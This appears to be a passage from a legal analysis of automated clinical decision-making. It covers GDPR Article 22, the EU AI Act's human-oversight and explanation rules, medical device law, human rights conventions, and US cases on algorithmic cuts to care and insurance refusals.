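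A clinic could meet this standard for the rule that cancels prescriptions with one sentence: "We would have renewed your tablets if you had had a blood test in the past 12 months." The same kind of explanation is useless for a retinal image, because it would only tell the patient that a different retina would have produced a different result. The clinic could instead name the signs the software looks for, give the patient her score and the threshold for referral, and say whether one of her photographs was blurred.

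An opaque model is harder to explain. The clinic may know what data went in, what disease the model looks for and how often it is wrong, but not why a particular patient's score was low. The clinic could argue that the Court asked for the procedure and principles, and that it can describe those. But the Court also said the right covers the result of the decision, and general facts about a model may not explain one patient's result. A fluent explanation that does not match how the software reached its result would not satisfy the requirement either. The judgment does not ban opaque systems, but it makes them legally risky for decisions that nobody reviews.

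A company cannot automatically refuse to explain a decision to protect a trade secret. If it believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access to information when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. A clinic might not have its supplier's secrets, so its contract should require the supplier to hand them over when an authority asks. Otherwise the clinic could be required to give a patient an explanation that it cannot provide.

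A clinic normally has a month to answer a request under these rights and can take two more if the request is complex, which is too slow for a patient who thinks the software has missed a melanoma. The rights also depend on how the decision was made. The woman whose ophthalmologist reviewed the image can ask for a copy of her photographs and records, but *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* gives her no clear right to an explanation of the software, even if it influenced the doctor. The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which may help in some of these cases.

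### Consent without a human alternative

A clinic needs explicit consent for automated decisions unless a law authorises them. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and the patient must be able to withdraw it. According to the recitals, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or can't refuse without detriment, and it is unlikely to be valid where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly with a public authority.

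Suppose the clinic tells the woman with diabetes that she can have her eyes checked by software or not at all. She signs the form, but refusing would have meant going without a test that protects her sight. That is a serious detriment, so her consent is probably invalid. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook, the Court of Justice said that people must be able to refuse data processing that a service does not need and still use the service. Where necessary, the company must offer an equivalent alternative, if need be for an appropriate fee. By the same reasoning, a clinic should offer an examination by a person.

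An alternative to the software may not be equivalent if the patient has to wait much longer for it. If the software gives a result today and an ophthalmologist can see the patient in three weeks, most people could refuse the software without much harm. If the wait is nine months, a patient with poorly controlled diabetes is under pressure to accept it. The clinic should then at least give priority to patients for whom waiting is dangerous.

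A charity that brings the software to a district that has never had eye tests could argue that patients who refuse are no worse off than before. A public health service that closed its eye clinic and then asked for consent to the replacement would have a weaker argument. Even so, the charity's patients have only one way to get a test, and a regulator might not accept that they consented freely. A law authorising the software would be a more secure legal basis there than consent.

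Consent is even less suitable for ranking patients, because those who refuse still have to be compared with everyone else and may fear that they will lose a place if they refuse. A statute could set one ranking method for everyone and give each patient a right to human review.

Under the recitals, solely automated decisions with significant effects should not be made about children. The Working Party did not treat this as an absolute ban, because Article 22 doesn't mention children. A European clinic repeating the American trial of autonomous retinal screening in young people would still need a strong justification and safeguards designed for their age group.

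### Reform in the EU and the United Kingdom

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would list the circumstances in which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

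EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), which represents the Austrian Chamber of Labour in Brussels, said the proposal would make automated decisions easier. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the EU's data protection regulators thought the changes needed clarification to be meaningful and legally sound.

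The effect on medicine would be smaller than these objections suggest. The Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 but leaving the rule on health data in place. An online pharmacy could argue more easily that it needed automated decisions to carry out its contracts, but it could still base those decisions on patients' health data only with explicit consent or under a suitable law.

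The change may not survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to have dropped the restructuring of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that under this position an organisation could treat an access request as excessive if it can demonstrate an "abusive intention", such as sending many near-identical requests only to cause harm. A patient's single request to know why software refused her a referral should not count as excessive.

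Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Clinics have to follow the current Article 22 until a new law takes effect.

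The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds if they do not use sensitive data. They must tell people about the decisions and let them give their views, get human intervention and contest the result.

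For health data, the Act keeps a restriction close to the EU's. The patient must explicitly consent, or the decision must serve a substantial public interest on the terms set by UK law and be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Skin cancer software that discharges patients in England without a dermatologist uses health data, so the stricter rule applies to it.

A National Health Service (NHS) hospital could argue that its statutory functions authorise solely automated health decisions, since UK law treats some data processing for statutory purposes as being in the substantial public interest. A critic could reply that a general duty to provide care does not authorise a hospital to let software decide who receives it, a doubt that specific legislation would remove.

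The Act also settles part of the dispute about the nurse by defining a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. In the UK, a nurse who can only forward the result therefore does not take the decision outside the restriction. Anyone assessing her involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. UK courts may take *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* into account but do not have to follow them. Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of cases, so a future government could tighten the test for clinics or accept a brief sign-off.

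## Human oversight under the EU AI Act and medical device law

The GDPR restricts automated decisions about people, while the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that make or inform those decisions. Most of the Act's duties, including human oversight, apply to high-risk AI systems. The Act divides these duties between "providers", who develop a system and put it on the market, and "deployers", such as hospitals, who use it.

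### How clinical AI becomes high-risk

Under Article 6, clinical AI can be high-risk because of the kind of product it is or because of how it is used. The product route has two conditions, and the European Commission stresses that both must be met. The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that product must require assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale.

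Most diagnostic software meets both conditions. The EU's Medical Device Regulation is on the list, and it puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Independent organisations called notified bodies certify devices above class I. Freyer and colleagues therefore expect decision-support software in intensive care to be high-risk in most cases, even when a doctor makes every decision. The retinal, chest X-ray and skin systems that can clear patients on their own are all above class I.

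AI that is not a medical device can still be high-risk if Annex III of the Act lists its use. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. Point 5(d) covers systems used to dispatch emergency services and triage emergency patients.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* classes software as high-risk if a local authority uses it to share out limited home-care hours among eligible people. A public health service that ranked heart failure patients for home nursing would therefore probably be using a high-risk system. *Essential Services* also classes software that invites people to a mammogram as high-risk if it also evaluates whether they are eligible. Software that only identifies people who need preventive care falls outside the list of high-risk uses, provided nobody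 uses the results to prioritise or exclude anyone.

A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official who must also review the relevant information in them. Systems that profile people, which includes automatically evaluating a person's health, can never be exempt, and the exemption does not apply to medical devices.

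Software can still be high-risk when a person takes part in the decision. The Commission gives the example of software that assesses applications for health care and suggests which ones an outside body should examine in depth. This software is high-risk even if an official decides whether to forward each application, because its assessment is a decisive step.

Emergency triage software is harder to classify. The Commission's example of a listed use is software that prioritises emergency patients without clinically assessing or diagnosing them. Software that predicts sepsis from a patient's pulse and blood pressure would do both, and would normally be high-risk as a medical device instead. But point 5(d) does not exclude software that assesses or diagnoses patients, so a patient could argue that the sepsis software is also a listed use. The classification affects the patient's rights because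 several of the Act's protections apply only to listed uses.

These examples come from draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, about three months after the Act's deadline for them. The consultation ran until 23 June, and in September the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred to a draft. The guidelines will not be binding even when final. According to the commentary *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they also do not address how to comply with duties such as human oversight.

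Some autonomous software falls outside the Act. The clinic's rule that cancels repeat prescriptions is fixed and was written by a person, so it is probably not an "AI system" under the Act, although the GDPR still covers it.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

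The system must enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

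The duty concerning automation bias is the weakest of these, because a person can be aware of the bias and still be affected by it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that a regulator can check whether a hospital has assigned and trained an overseer, but can't easily check whether the overseer would catch an error.

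### Whether a person must approve each output

The text of Article 14 suggests that it permits autonomous operation. It requires that people be able to oversee the system, not that they approve its outputs. It also requires oversight to match the system's "level of autonomy", which would be odd if every output needed approval. Finally, it treats automation bias as a particular concern for systems that advise human decision-makers, which implies that other high-risk systems do more than advise.

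The fourth and strongest reason is that the legislators explicitly required human approval before action for another kind of system, but not for medical ones. Under Article 14(5), when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

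The best argument on the other side is that an overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation". If software files a report that nobody opens, no one is in a position to override it. But the article also mentions reversing an output, which a person can do after it has taken effect. A radiologist who finds a wrongly cleared X-ray the next morning can withdraw the report and call the patient back.

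Article 14 therefore does not seem to forbid autonomous clinical AI, though no court has decided the point. Bauer also reads it as requiring that a person be able to override the system, but not that one be present. Effective oversight is still a demanding condition. The ability to reverse an output offers little protection if errors do serious harm before anyone could find them, or if nobody has a way of finding them. The provider would then need to build in other controls, such as strict limits on which cases the software may decide, or have a person approve each output.

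### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a person takes part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act depends on whether a person can correct the system. Baum and Laux argue that well-designed oversight under Article 14 may protect people better than the human involvement Article 22's wording seems to require, since a person can take part by approving every decision unread, without correcting any.

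A hospital can satisfy one article and breach the other, as three ways of handling a chest X-ray show.

| Arrangement | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Software files normal reports unread, and a radiologist audits a sample and can stop the system | Solely automated, so the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent or a suitable law | Can be adequate |
| A clerk forwards every result and can't change it | Probably still solely automated | Inadequate unless someone else oversees the system |
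| A radiologist reads every X-ray properly, but nobody tracks the software's errors or can suspend it | Not solely automated | Probably inadequate |

The first arrangement may be the safest for patients as a group, but it does little for a patient whose own X-ray was not in the sample. Article 22 of the GDPR gives her a right she can enforce herself, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act puts a duty on the company that made the software. Complying with the AI Act doesn't make an automated decision lawful under the GDPR, so a hospital that wants software to decide alone has to satisfy both.

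Baum and Laux accept that the same person may both take part in decisions and oversee the system, but warn that the roles conflict. A radiologist who works through AI-drafted reports all day gets used to the software and may lose the detachment she needs to judge it. They suggest having an independent person look for patterns across many cases, or designing the system to show where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

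### Duties of hospitals

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't require these people to be doctors, and it lets the hospital decide how to organise the work. But a radiologist doesn't have the necessary authority if she needs a manager's permission to suspend the software, or the necessary support if she has no working time set aside to audit it.

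The hospital must also monitor the system and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people at risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately.

Hospitals must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be enough for a system that detects broken wrists, because a patient whose wrist still hurts will soon come back. It is too short for software that looks for lung cancer, because a missed tumour may not cause symptoms for a year, and by then the logs could be gone.

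Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, and the Act's recitals mention health care as one such service. They must describe:

- the process in which they will use the system
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups it is likely to affect
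- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Article 27 requires less than the measurement of group effects that Heinrichs proposes, because a health service could comply by describing the risks without measuring anything. The article also doesn't require the service to consult patients.

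Article 27 also applies only to listed uses. A public health service would have to assess software that ranks patients for home nursing, but not software that checks X-rays for cancer, unless that software also had a listed use. The duty in Article 26 to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system has the same limit.

### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a patient would ask the hospital, not the software company.

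The right to an explanation under Article 86 is wider in one respect than the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions, because it also applies when a person made the decision with AI's help. If a nurse used software to rank patients for home care and then decided the order herself, a patient who lost their place could ask what part the software played. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR will often cover decisions that software makes alone. An opinion piece by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect for this reason.

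The larger limit for patients is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems "listed in Annex III". Annex III does not include diagnostic devices that are high-risk only because a notified body must assess them. The woman whose ophthalmologist agreed with the retinal software therefore has no clear right to an explanation of it under the AI Act or the GDPR.

Point 5(a) concerns eligibility, and diagnosing a disease is different from deciding who is entitled to treatment for it. The patient could still argue that the software was a listed use, because a "no referral" result in a public health service decides whether she gets specialist care. Her argument has some force where the result automatically closes her case. But if every diagnosis that affected access to care counted as an eligibility decision, the list would cover most diagnostic software in public hospitals, and the legislators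 could easily have said so if they had intended that.

It is hard to justify letting patients ask for an explanation when AI helps to decide who gets a nursing place, but not when it helps to decide whether they have cancer. A doctor who relied on an opaque system may not know why a patient's result was negative, and a device's certification doesn't explain individual results. This weakens the argument that patients are protected because a doctor can explain the diagnosis and a notified body has checked the device.

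### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original deadlines were August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements have not changed.

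The legislators said they delayed the duties because the technical standards were late and some countries were late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply then even if the standards are not ready.

Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, this is judged for each type and model. A hospital could therefore keep using a chest X-ray system from before August 2028 without the Article 14 or Article 26 duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change, and the original Act set the deadline at August 2030.

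The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, and the postponement that Legal 500 describes covers a different chapter, but that chapter contains the rule that makes listed systems high-risk. If a patient asks for an explanation before December 2027, a hospital could reasonably reply that no system is yet high-risk for this purpose.

Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. This duty already helps patients when a chatbot asks about their symptoms, but not when software they never deal with processes their X-rays.

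### The proposed reform of device law

In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the medical device rules that would also move those rules from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B. Devices could still be classified as high-risk, but Articles 14 and 26 would no longer bind their makers or the hospitals that use them.

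The Commission would instead be expected to add AI requirements to device law, taking into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those include Article 14, so a duty to design for oversight could return in another form. Hospitals' duties might not return, because they are in a separate part of the Act. Device law already requires monitoring after sale and evidence of safety, but it has no general equivalent of hospitals' duty to assign competent overseers with the authority to intervene.

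Device makers reasonably complain that two overlapping sets of rules create extra paperwork for the same product. Moving devices to Section B would address that, but patients would be worse off if the move also removed the hospital's duties. Putting more software in class I would have a similar effect, because software that needs no outside assessment is not high-risk under the product route.

The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal. On 20 November 2026 Legal 500 still listed medical devices among the products that will come under the high-risk duties in August 2028, which suggests the proposed change had not taken effect.

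### An autonomous chest X-ray system

Suppose a company launches new chest X-ray software in 2029, and medical device law has not changed by then. A public hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year. The software files the final report on 4,000 that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

The company must get the software certified by a notified body for use without a radiologist. If the certificate is based on a radiologist reading every image, the hospital can't rely on it to let the software report alone. The company must also tell the hospital where the software is unreliable, for example on X-rays of children or images from a portable machine. It should build the software to pass such cases to a radiologist.

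To meet Article 14, the software should let an overseer see which X-rays it has cleared and how close each one came to the threshold for review. She also needs to be able to withdraw a report and reopen the case, and to stop the software in a "safe state". If it simply shuts down, X-rays could pile up unread, so stopping it should send every new X-ray to the radiologists' queue.

To protect the audit from automation bias, the company could have the software mix cleared X-rays into the radiologist's ordinary work without marking them.

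The hospital has to name the people who will oversee the software and give them time to do it. In their radiology example, Gaube and colleagues divide similar work between a senior radiologist, who audits diagnoses, and clinical safety officers, who watch for a decline in the AI's performance. The hospital might have radiologists read every cleared X-ray for a month after each software update or change of X-ray machine. At two minutes each, about 333 images would take 11 hours. In other months they could read a random sample.

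The overseers should also be told about patients found to have lung cancer after a normal report, since an audit of 333 images may contain no missed cancers. If several of these patients were X-rayed on the same new machine, the senior radiologist should be able to suspend the software that day and have people reread the earlier images.

Suppose a 58-year-old man with a cough gets one of the 4,000 normal reports. The AI Act doesn't require the hospital to tell him that software wrote it, to assess the effect on his fundamental rights or to explain the result. This is because the software counts as high-risk only as a medical device. If he thinks the company or the hospital has broken the Act, he can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the complaint won't get his X-ray read again.

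The GDPR gives the patient more rights because nobody read the image. The hospital needed his explicit consent or a law that authorised the decision, and it had to tell him that the decision was automated. He can ask how the software reached its result and have a person review the result.

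## Human rights, due process and discrimination law

Human rights law gives the man whose chest X-ray nobody read another way to challenge the result, and it applies whether software or a doctor made the decision. But its rules are general and mostly bind states, so a patient usually needs a court to decide what those rules require of a particular hospital.

### Rights and the bodies they bind

The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces the Convention. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. The Oviedo Convention of 1997, another Council of Europe treaty, deals with medicine. It binds only the countries that have ratified it, which do not include Germany or the United Kingdom.

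| What is at stake for the patient | ECHR | EU Charter | Oviedo Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over her body and health information | Article 8 | Articles 3, 7 and 8 | Articles 5 and 10 |
| Her life | Article 2 | Article 2 | No separate article |
| Equal treatment | Article 14 | Article 21 | Articles 1 and 11 |
| Access to care | No general right | Article 35 | Article 3 |
| A remedy | Article 13 | Article 47 | Articles 23 and 24 |

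A patient can't bring a case against a private clinic in the European Court of Human Rights, but she can argue there that the state failed to protect her from the clinic. In *Egenberger* (2018), a German employment case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that people can rely on Articles 21 (non-discrimination) and 47 (effective remedy) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights against a private organisation when EU law governs the dispute. Where it doesn't, patients have to use national law against private providers.

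A single medical mistake rarely breaches the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017) concerned a man who died after nasal surgery and several hospital stays. The European Court of Human Rights held that states must require public and private hospitals to protect patients' lives, but that a doctor's error does not by itself breach Article 2. A state may breach it if a known, systemic failure deprives someone of life-saving emergency treatment. This could happen if triage software kept ranking stroke patients too low and the health ministry knew but did nothing.

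Portugal breached its duty to investigate the death properly. This duty matters for opaque systems because an inquiry may be unable to establish why a patient died if the hospital has deleted the software's logs.

Article 8 can give patients access to the records behind a decision. In *K.H. and Others v. Slovakia* (2009), eight Roma women suspected that hospitals had sterilised them without their consent. The hospitals let them read their files and take notes, but not make photocopies. The European Court of Human Rights held that refusing the photocopies breached Article 8. The judgment supports a patient who wants copies of her retinal photographs, but it doesn't establish a right to learn how a model interpreted them.

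### Consent, professional standards and access under Oviedo

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship* (Mittelstadt, 2021) applies the rules of the Oviedo Convention to medical AI. Mittelstadt wrote the report for the Council of Europe as an outside expert, so its conclusions are not binding. But the European Court of Human Rights uses the Convention to help interpret the ECHR, so the Convention's rules can also influence ECHR cases.

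Article 5 of the Oviedo Convention requires free and informed consent before any medical intervention. The treaty's explanatory report says patients must be told about the general risks and about any that arise from their own characteristics, such as age or another illness. If the developers of skin cancer software tested it on few people with dark skin, a patient with dark skin should therefore know this before relying on the result.

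Mittelstadt suggests that when AI supplies the clinical expertise, the duty to explain seems to pass from the doctor to the system or its manufacturer. A doctor who remains involved can translate the system's explanation for the patient, but a chatbot that diagnoses patients directly may have to provide the explanation itself.

He also reports that many hospitals treat software that ranks patients by risk as an administrative tool and don't tell patients about it. Yet some hospitals ask for explicit consent to use a system that predicts who may die within 48 hours. Classifying software as administrative is a poor reason to withhold information, since a risk score can determine which patient a doctor sees first.

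Consent lets a patient refuse an intervention, but it is less useful when she has been denied care. If software denies her home nursing, she needs a right to care. Under Article 3, states must take appropriate measures to provide "equitable access to health care of appropriate quality", taking account of needs and resources. The explanatory report defines equitable access as a satisfactory degree of care without unjustified discrimination, not absolute equality.

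A state could therefore offer autonomous eye screening in a district without ophthalmologists and still comply with Article 3. The screening would be harder to defend if the results were much less accurate there, or if patients with positive results could not get treatment. Mittelstadt adds that unequal access or standards of care could also breach the ECHR's ban on discrimination.

Article 4 requires medical interventions to follow "relevant professional obligations and standards". Mittelstadt argues that any reduction in oversight by health professionals could breach it, especially where chatbots care for patients directly. He asks whether a triage chatbot can count as a "person" performing a "medical act".

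However, according to the explanatory report, competence is judged by current scientific knowledge, and medicine may allow several courses of action. A clinic that used autonomous retinal screening could comply with Article 4 if it followed national professional standards that allowed the practice, but could be in breach if those standards adopted the World Medical Association's rule that a physician must review every output. Article 4 leaves much of the decision about human review to national law and the medical profession.

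The Council of Europe biomedicine committee's later *Report on the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare and Its Impact* (2024) recommends "human meaningful control" of medical AI. It says patients should be able to refuse AI and get a second opinion without it, where possible. It also warns that richer patients could see doctors while poorer ones get chatbots. These recommendations are not official policy, and they would give patients access to a human without requiring a human to approve every result.

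### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024) has also drawn up the first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It had 21 signatories by June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from the Council's member states. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that by September only the EU had ratified it. Until the treaty enters into force, signatories must not undermine its purpose, but patients can't rely on its safeguards as binding treaty duties.

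Once the convention is in force, Article 14 will require states to ensure that people can get effective remedies when AI violates their human rights. People must have enough information to contest a decision that AI made or "substantially informed", and they must be able to complain to an authority. Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards when AI significantly affects human rights. Both articles apply through existing human rights law, and states have some freedom to decide which systems meet these thresholds.

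The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says the safeguards in Article 15 should include human oversight, such as review by a person before or after the decision. Human-on-the-loop arrangements could therefore satisfy the article. Where appropriate, the overseer should have the competence, training and authority to carry out that oversight. The report also accepts that even a system's designers sometimes can't trace how it reached a result.

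The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights applies directly to public authorities and to private organisations acting for them. For other private organisations, each state must address the risks but can choose how. Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that the EU will do this through the AI Act and that other EU laws may contribute.

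This choice could leave a gap for patients. If a private clinic's ophthalmologist relied heavily on retinal software, the convention's principle would entitle the patient to enough information to contest the decision. But the AI Act's right to an explanation generally doesn't cover diagnostic devices, so the EU would have to guarantee that information through another law.

### Idaho's budget formula

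American courts have ruled on algorithms that cut people's care. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". A public benefit can count as property for someone who already receives it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required states to hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments.

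*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned an Idaho programme that pays for people with developmental disabilities to live at home instead of in an institution. In 2011, many participants learned that a new formula had reduced their budgets, although their needs had not changed. Some lost 20 or 30 per cent, according to Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, which represented them. When he asked how the formula worked, the state replied that it was a trade secret.

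The court made the state disclose the formula, and experts then found serious flaws. Eppink said the state had discarded about two-thirds of its historical records because of errors and built the formula from the rest. A participant could not have discovered this from a letter that stated only her new budget, and correcting her own record would not have fixed the formula.

In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that barred Idaho from cutting budgets without adequate notice. In 2016 the trial judge, B. Lynn Winmill, held that the formula itself was so unreliable that it cut people's budgets arbitrarily, which violated due process. He ordered the state to correct the formula, test it regularly, and give participants a fairer chance to appeal. The state later agreed in a settlement to develop a new method.

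The ruling did not require a human to set each budget. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's interest, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and the burden on the government. This test favours requiring human review if reviewers catch many wrong cuts, but a reviewer who approves every cut adds to the government's burden without reducing the risk of error.

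Due process gives patients limited protection, partly because it binds governments but not most private hospitals. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court held that private nursing homes were not acting for the state when they decided to move patients to lower levels of care, even though the state paid for that care. A wrong diagnosis in a public hospital also differs from a cut to an existing benefit, so *K.W.* does not create a general right to an explanation of diagnostic AI.

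### Arkansas's home-care hours

*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) involved a similar cut but a different area of law. Arkansas pays carers to help people with physical disabilities wash, eat and get out of bed. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their own judgement to recommend how many hours of care they should get. After that, a nurse still visited to ask questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put the person into a group that largely determined their hours.

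The seven people who sued lost 43 per cent of their hours on average. They described going without food, staying in soiled clothes and facing a higher risk of falls. The Verge reported in 2018 that another recipient, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and that her nurse could not explain why.

The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the algorithm for the seven people, finding that the state had probably broken the rule-making procedure in Arkansas's Administrative Procedure Act. Agencies must tell the public about a proposed rule and let people comment, but the state's notice had not made clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. In 2018 the trial court held the change invalid until the state adopted it properly.

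Opacity therefore kept people from objecting to a method that the state had not properly announced, and kept recipients from finding errors in its calculations. According to The Verge, the lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people. Having a nurse in the room had not protected them, because she could not explain or change the result.

*Ledgerwood* relied on rule-making law, which gives the public a say before an agency adopts a rule. The state could therefore have reintroduced the algorithm after giving proper notice and considering comments, and it did move to another algorithmic assessment in 2019. *K.W.* relied on due process, which protects the individual to whom an agency applies a rule. Announcing the formula more clearly would not have been enough in that case, because the Constitution did not allow the state to cut benefits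 with such an unreliable method.

### Laws on insurance refusals

Some American laws require a human to decide. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use software to judge whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating provider's recommendation. Texas and Arizona passed related laws in 2025.

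The law does not expressly bar software from approving care, and insurers generally understand it to allow automatic approvals. But it also says that only a health professional may make "a determination of medical necessity", which could include an approval.

Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, has a similar rule. Before a plan refuses any part of a request for care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review the request. In 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare said that plans could use software to predict how long a patient would need rehabilitation, but could not end her care based on that prediction alone.

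Legislators had good reasons to focus on refusals. An insurer saves money by refusing care, so it has an incentive to find wrong approvals itself but to tolerate wrong refusals. An automatic refusal also overrides the treating doctor, who has already asked for the care.

Appeals correct only some of the errors. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of Medicare Advantage plans' refusals in 2023. The plans partly or fully reversed 81.7 per cent of the refusals appealed. Many people probably went without care that an appeal would have secured, although the unchallenged refusals may have been justified more often.

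Requiring a doctor's signature is not enough to ensure that a doctor properly reviews each case. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process helped it pay for routine care faster. California's requirement to consider the individual patient is meant to prevent such cursory review, but regulators would have to check how much time and information the doctors have.

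Treating refusals and approvals differently suits clinical decisions less well than insurance decisions, because there may be no earlier request from a doctor who knows the patient. When software renews lisinopril for the woman who takes potassium, the approval puts her at risk. Doctronic's pilot already follows the insurance pattern in one respect, since it sends doubtful cases to a physician, but that would not help her because the software approves her renewal.

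In retinal screening, wrongly deciding not to refer a patient is more dangerous than referring one unnecessarily. Rules for clinical AI should therefore direct most human attention to outputs that could cause serious harm unnoticed, whether they grant or withhold care.

### Indirect discrimination

Discrimination law can apply even if software never uses a patient's race or sex. The EU's Race Equality Directive, which covers public and private health care, defines indirect discrimination as a neutral rule or practice that puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a disadvantage. The practice is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. The ECHR also covers indirect discrimination. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), statistics helped show that the country had discriminated against Roma children by placing them in special schools.

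Suppose software that screens for skin cancer misses 20 per cent of melanomas in one ethnic group and 10 per cent in another. A clinic could defend using it by showing that it helps patients get diagnosed sooner. But if a different referral threshold or an appointment with a dermatologist would greatly reduce the missed cancers at a reasonable cost, the clinic would struggle to show that it needed to use the software in its current form.

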